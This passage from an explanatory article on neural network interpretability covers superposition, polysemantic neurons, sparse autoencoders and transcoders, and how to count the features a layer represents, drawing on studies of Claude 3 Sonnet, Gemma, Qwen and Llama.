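| Picture shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 |
| tree | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Each row is a direction. To test for a feature, the next layer can multiply the two activations by that feature's row and add the results. The total is about 1 for the feature that is present and at most 0.71 for the others, so a threshold of 0.8 tells all three apart. This is an example of superposition. The test fails if a picture shows both a dog and a car, because both activations are then 1 and the total for "tree" is 1.42. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

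We can label the two neurons with a probing dataset of 100 pictures: 40 of trees, 20 of dogs, 20 of cars and 20 of none of these. Neuron 1 fires on the 60 pictures of dogs or trees, and neuron 2 fires on the 60 pictures of cars or trees.

| Label | IoU with neuron 1 | IoU with neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| tree | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| dog | 0.33 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0.33 |
| dog OR tree | 1 | 0.50 |
| car OR tree | 0.50 | 1 |

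With one-word labels, both neurons are labelled "tree" and concept uniqueness is 0 per cent. With two concepts, each neuron has its own formula and uniqueness is 100 per cent. Mu and Andreas found the same pattern, but here it would be wrong to conclude either that the layer has two tree detectors or that each neuron has its own concept. Removing neurons could also mislead, by making the two look like copies that pool their signals. Without neuron 1, a tree gives activations of 0 and 0.71, and no test reaches 0.8. The same happens without neuron 2. Only the effect on other concepts suggests that they are not copies, since removing neuron 1 also affects dogs and removing neuron 2 also affects cars.

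Large layers can represent far more features with less confusion between them. Two random directions in a layer of n neurons typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,240 neurons, compared with 0.71 in the example.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a limit for a simpler scheme, in which each concept has its own set of neurons that all fire for it. With sets of one or two neurons, a layer of 512 could distinguish at most 131,328 concepts, compared with 512 if each concept needed its own neuron. A real layer may distinguish far fewer, since two different sets of neurons can fire on the same inputs.

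### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several concepts even if the layer has enough neurons for all of them. If "dog" gives two neurons activations of 0.71 and 0.71, and "car" gives them 0.71 and −0.71, the first neuron fires for both. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for the three features in the earlier example, because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of AlexNet, they created mixed units of this kind without adding any features.

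A neuron can also look polysemantic because the list of concepts lacks the right one, as could have happened with the vertical-rail detector. Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept in its own right, so on their view a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a chosen list of human concepts. They cite Cammarata (2026), who interprets InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron as a detector of one shared shape, although Olah and colleagues found no such shape.

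*In Search of Grandmother Cells* studied neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It measured what share of each neuron's association with a list of medical diagnoses belonged to a single diagnosis. The highest share was 0.73, for congenital malformations, and most neurons were not selective for any particular diagnosis. Superposition, a rotated set of features or an unsuitable list of concepts could each produce this result, so low selectivity alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

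### The case for counting learned features

If superposition is common, it makes more sense to count directions than neurons. Researchers look for them with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a list of activations x from a large dictionary of directions:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant, d_i is the direction of learned feature i, and f_i(x) is its strength, which is never negative. Training minimises

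‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which favours using only a few at a time. In the example with two neurons, the autoencoder could rebuild a tree from the dog and car directions at a strength of 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.42λ. A separate tree direction would reduce the penalty to λ, so training favours learning one. "Tree" then appears once in the dictionary, although it appeared in both neurons.

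Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

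To check whether the features were simply neurons, the researchers took a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary and correlated each one with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they inspected some of these best matches, the feature and the neuron had almost nothing in common.

They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and act as the simulator. The features scored significantly higher. In a manual check of 50 features and 50 neurons, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

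This is good evidence that the dictionary contains more than relabelled neurons. However, the residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, including attention layers, so a direction in it could combine many neurons even if each neuron were specialised. The correlations also include a neuron's weak firing, so they could be low for a feature that matches only its strongest firing. The dictionary is also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary.

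### The case for counting neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the neurons of a single feed-forward layer with features learned by transcoders. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has incoming and outgoing weights, so the two can be compared directly.

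The neurons in these models are gated, and their strong positive and strong negative activations correspond to different input directions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its incoming and outgoing weights each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 in some tests) with the corresponding weights of the same unit. Both thresholds are far above chance. In Gemma 3 4B, a random input direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with the closest of the layer's 20,480 units.

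The table gives results for some of the 13 transcoders, measured two-thirds of the way through each model with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Neuron features as a share of all firing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 features | 39.4% | 64.9% |
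| Llama 3.1 8B, about 131,000 features | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary but account for more than half of the firing, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary depends heavily on its size, as the two Llama rows show. The early layers of Gemma 3 4B have almost no neuron features.

These results conflict less with those from Claude 3 Sonnet than they seem to. The 82 per cent figure is a share of dictionary entries, and most entries in these transcoders don't match a neuron either. If Templeton and colleagues had weighted features by how often they fired, neurons might have looked more important.

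Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested which features reappear when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 9,800 features in a dictionary of 32,000 reappeared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million, 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger therefore only a little more than doubled the number of reproducible features, to roughly the number of units in the layer.

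But the result depends on how the transcoder is trained. These transcoders kept only the 64 strongest features for each token, and many of their other features stayed close to their random starting directions, which would make them differ between runs. With a training method that gives each feature its own threshold, 67,000 of 262,000 features reappeared, and only 13,000 features in total were neuron features. Most of the reproducible features in that dictionary must therefore not be single neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what they are.

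Another test replaced the layer's output with one built only from its most active neurons, adjusted by a trained linear map. The model's predictions changed less than they did with transcoders, even though transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

They also gave an AI judge passages that activated two different units and asked it to match a new passage to one of the two units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activations. This may partly explain why random neurons did badly in Claude 3 Sonnet.

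Learned features have a clear advantage over neurons for some narrow concepts. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the single unit that best detected each pair in Gemma 3 4B. They then checked whether the passage that most strongly activated the unit contained the pair. The passage contained it for 75.6 per cent of pairs when the units were transcoder features, and for almost none when they were neurons.

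Their example of the colour red is closest to the imaginary tree. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and has no dedicated "red" neuron. The transcoder combines between two and four neurons into features that respond only to red. Someone counting neurons would find "red" several times, although no neuron detects red by itself.

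### Why neurons might specialise during training

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* gives a theoretical reason for neurons to specialise. It studies data that fall into clusters, where a different property of the input matters in each. For example, house prices might depend on garden size in villages and on distance to a station in cities. A neuron could then be useful by responding to one cluster and to the property that matters there.

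The experiments use networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and artificial data with 25 clusters. Each cluster has a centre μ_c and a direction v_c along which the answer varies. Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A neuron with incoming weights w is specialised if, for some cluster c,

√((w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²) / ‖w‖ ≥ 0.9

The score is 1 if the weights depend only on that cluster's centre and direction. The table covers four types of neuron, and the last two are gated like those in modern language models. It includes only active neurons, which account for 99.9 per cent of the total importance of the layer's weights. A specialised neuron counts as monosemantic if its cluster provides more than half of the neuron's activation energy (its average squared activation).

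| Type of neuron | Active neurons | Specialised | Specialised neurons per cluster | Monosemantic, among specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 24 | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 13 | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 7 | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 6 | 71.8% |

The averages per cluster follow from the two columns before them. Neurons in these networks specialise, but many specialise in the same cluster.

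A theorem for a simplified version of the task helps to explain why. The neurons start with very small random weights, so they hardly affect each other early in training. Each one drifts towards a single cluster, which depends only on its starting direction. Every cluster is equally likely, and the neurons' choices are independent. With K clusters and m neurons, the chance that every cluster has at least one neuron is at least 1 − η if

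m ≥ K ln(K / η)

With 156 neurons, or about six per cluster, a layer has a 95 per cent chance of covering all 25 clusters. Because each neuron's cluster is independent of the others', the layer needs spare neurons to be fairly sure of covering every cluster, so several neurons end up covering the same one.

The paper also proves that specialising can reduce the number of examples needed to learn this kind of task. With a suitable size limit, a network can learn the task from a number of examples that grows as a power of the number of clusters, while methods that use one set of features for all clusters need a number that grows faster than any power.

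The evidence doesn't extend far beyond this setting. The proof that neurons specialise covers only early training, assumes extremely small starting weights and a particular mathematical relation between input and answer, and does not establish that the neurons are monosemantic. The experiments also use thousands of neurons for 25 clusters, so there is little need for superposition, but a language model probably has many more features than neurons.

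### Repetition among learned features

The number of learned features in a layer depends on the size of the dictionary, much as the number of different labels depends on formula length. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the 1-million-feature dictionary, two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one, although Claude 3 Sonnet's activations were the same each time. This is called feature splitting, in which several narrower features divide up the inputs that activated a broader one.

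Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens gets its own feature only when the dictionary has about a billion active features. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes many of the extra features in larger dictionaries as more selective versions of existing ones.

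*Attribution-Guided Distillation* also describes a related effect, feature absorption. A feature for numbers, for example, may stop firing on dates once the dictionary has a separate feature for dates. The formula for the number feature would then be "number AND NOT date", but the exception arises because the autoencoder keeps the number of active features low, and it need not correspond to anything in the model.

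The training objective explains why such pairs are unstable. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), learned features are stable when switching one off leaves the others free to take all their usual values. "Animal" and "dog" fail this condition, because an input without an animal cannot contain a dog.

The count can level off. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this in small networks with 64 hidden neurons, on a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With a strong enough penalty on active features, the number of features levelled off. With a weak penalty it kept growing, as single features split into artificial fragments, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. Nobody knows the right number for a large language model in advance, so it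 is harder to tell which penalty gives a meaningful count.

Dictionaries can also contain near-duplicates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists too weak a sparsity penalty, unbalanced training data and poor optimisation among the causes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranges features in a tree and measures the IoU between the inputs that activate each feature and those that activate its closest sibling. The IoU was above 0.5 for about 1,700 features from CLIP and about 700 from DINO, both image models. Most features were quite distinct, and the paper treats those above 0.5 only as potentially redundant.

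Features in the Gemma 3 27B transcoder repeatedly match the same neurons. About 97,000 features match a neuron, but the layer has only 21,504 neurons, or 43,008 units when positive and negative activations count separately. Each unit therefore has more than two matching features on average. These features need not be duplicates, because two features can each have a similarity of 0.6 with the same neuron and still be quite different from each other.

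Whether two features count as the same depends on what one compares. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists four options: their directions, when they fire, their effects on the output and their written explanations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses directions, and proposes reporting the share of a dictionary's features that are active and not duplicates. This would be a better measure than dictionary size, but would still depend on how similar two directions must be to count as duplicates.

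### What combinations of units express

A concept can also depend on several units firing together. A ReLU unit in a sparse autoencoder fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. If a concept is surrounded by others, one boundary can't separate it from all of them, but several can. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with the F1 score, which is 1 if a unit fires on all of a concept's examples and on nothing else. For a surrounded concept, the score rose from 0.405 with the best single unit to 0.887 when seven units all had to fire. Each of the seven fired too broadly to detect the concept alone, but helped to exclude something else.

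Combinations are not always necessary, however. On real images and reviews, 13 of 15 concepts got their best ReLU score from several units. But when Zhang and colleagues also included autoencoders that keep only the strongest units for each input, 12 of the 15 got their best overall score from a single unit. Such a unit fires only when it is among the strongest, so it can pick out a narrower region by itself.

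Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of autoencoder units in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The units in each pair fired together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 31 per cent of the pairs, a written rule described the tokens that activated both units well (an F1 score above 0.7 on new tokens). For example, one unit responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs for sorting and arranging. They fired together on verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete".

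The tokens that activated only one unit of a pair were much harder to describe. Written rules for these tokens did no better than chance on new tokens, and a good rule existed for only 1 to 4 per cent of such differences. For most pairs, the shared tokens were the most typical ones for both units, and the rest were marginal. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the difference between two units as a feature.

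This doesn't undermine a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which describes a single neuron by subtracting one human concept from others. It matters more for the differences between two long formulas. If the neurons of an image model behave like these autoencoder units, two neurons with much in common may differ mainly in marginal cases, and the extra concepts that make their labels unique may describe little beyond those cases.
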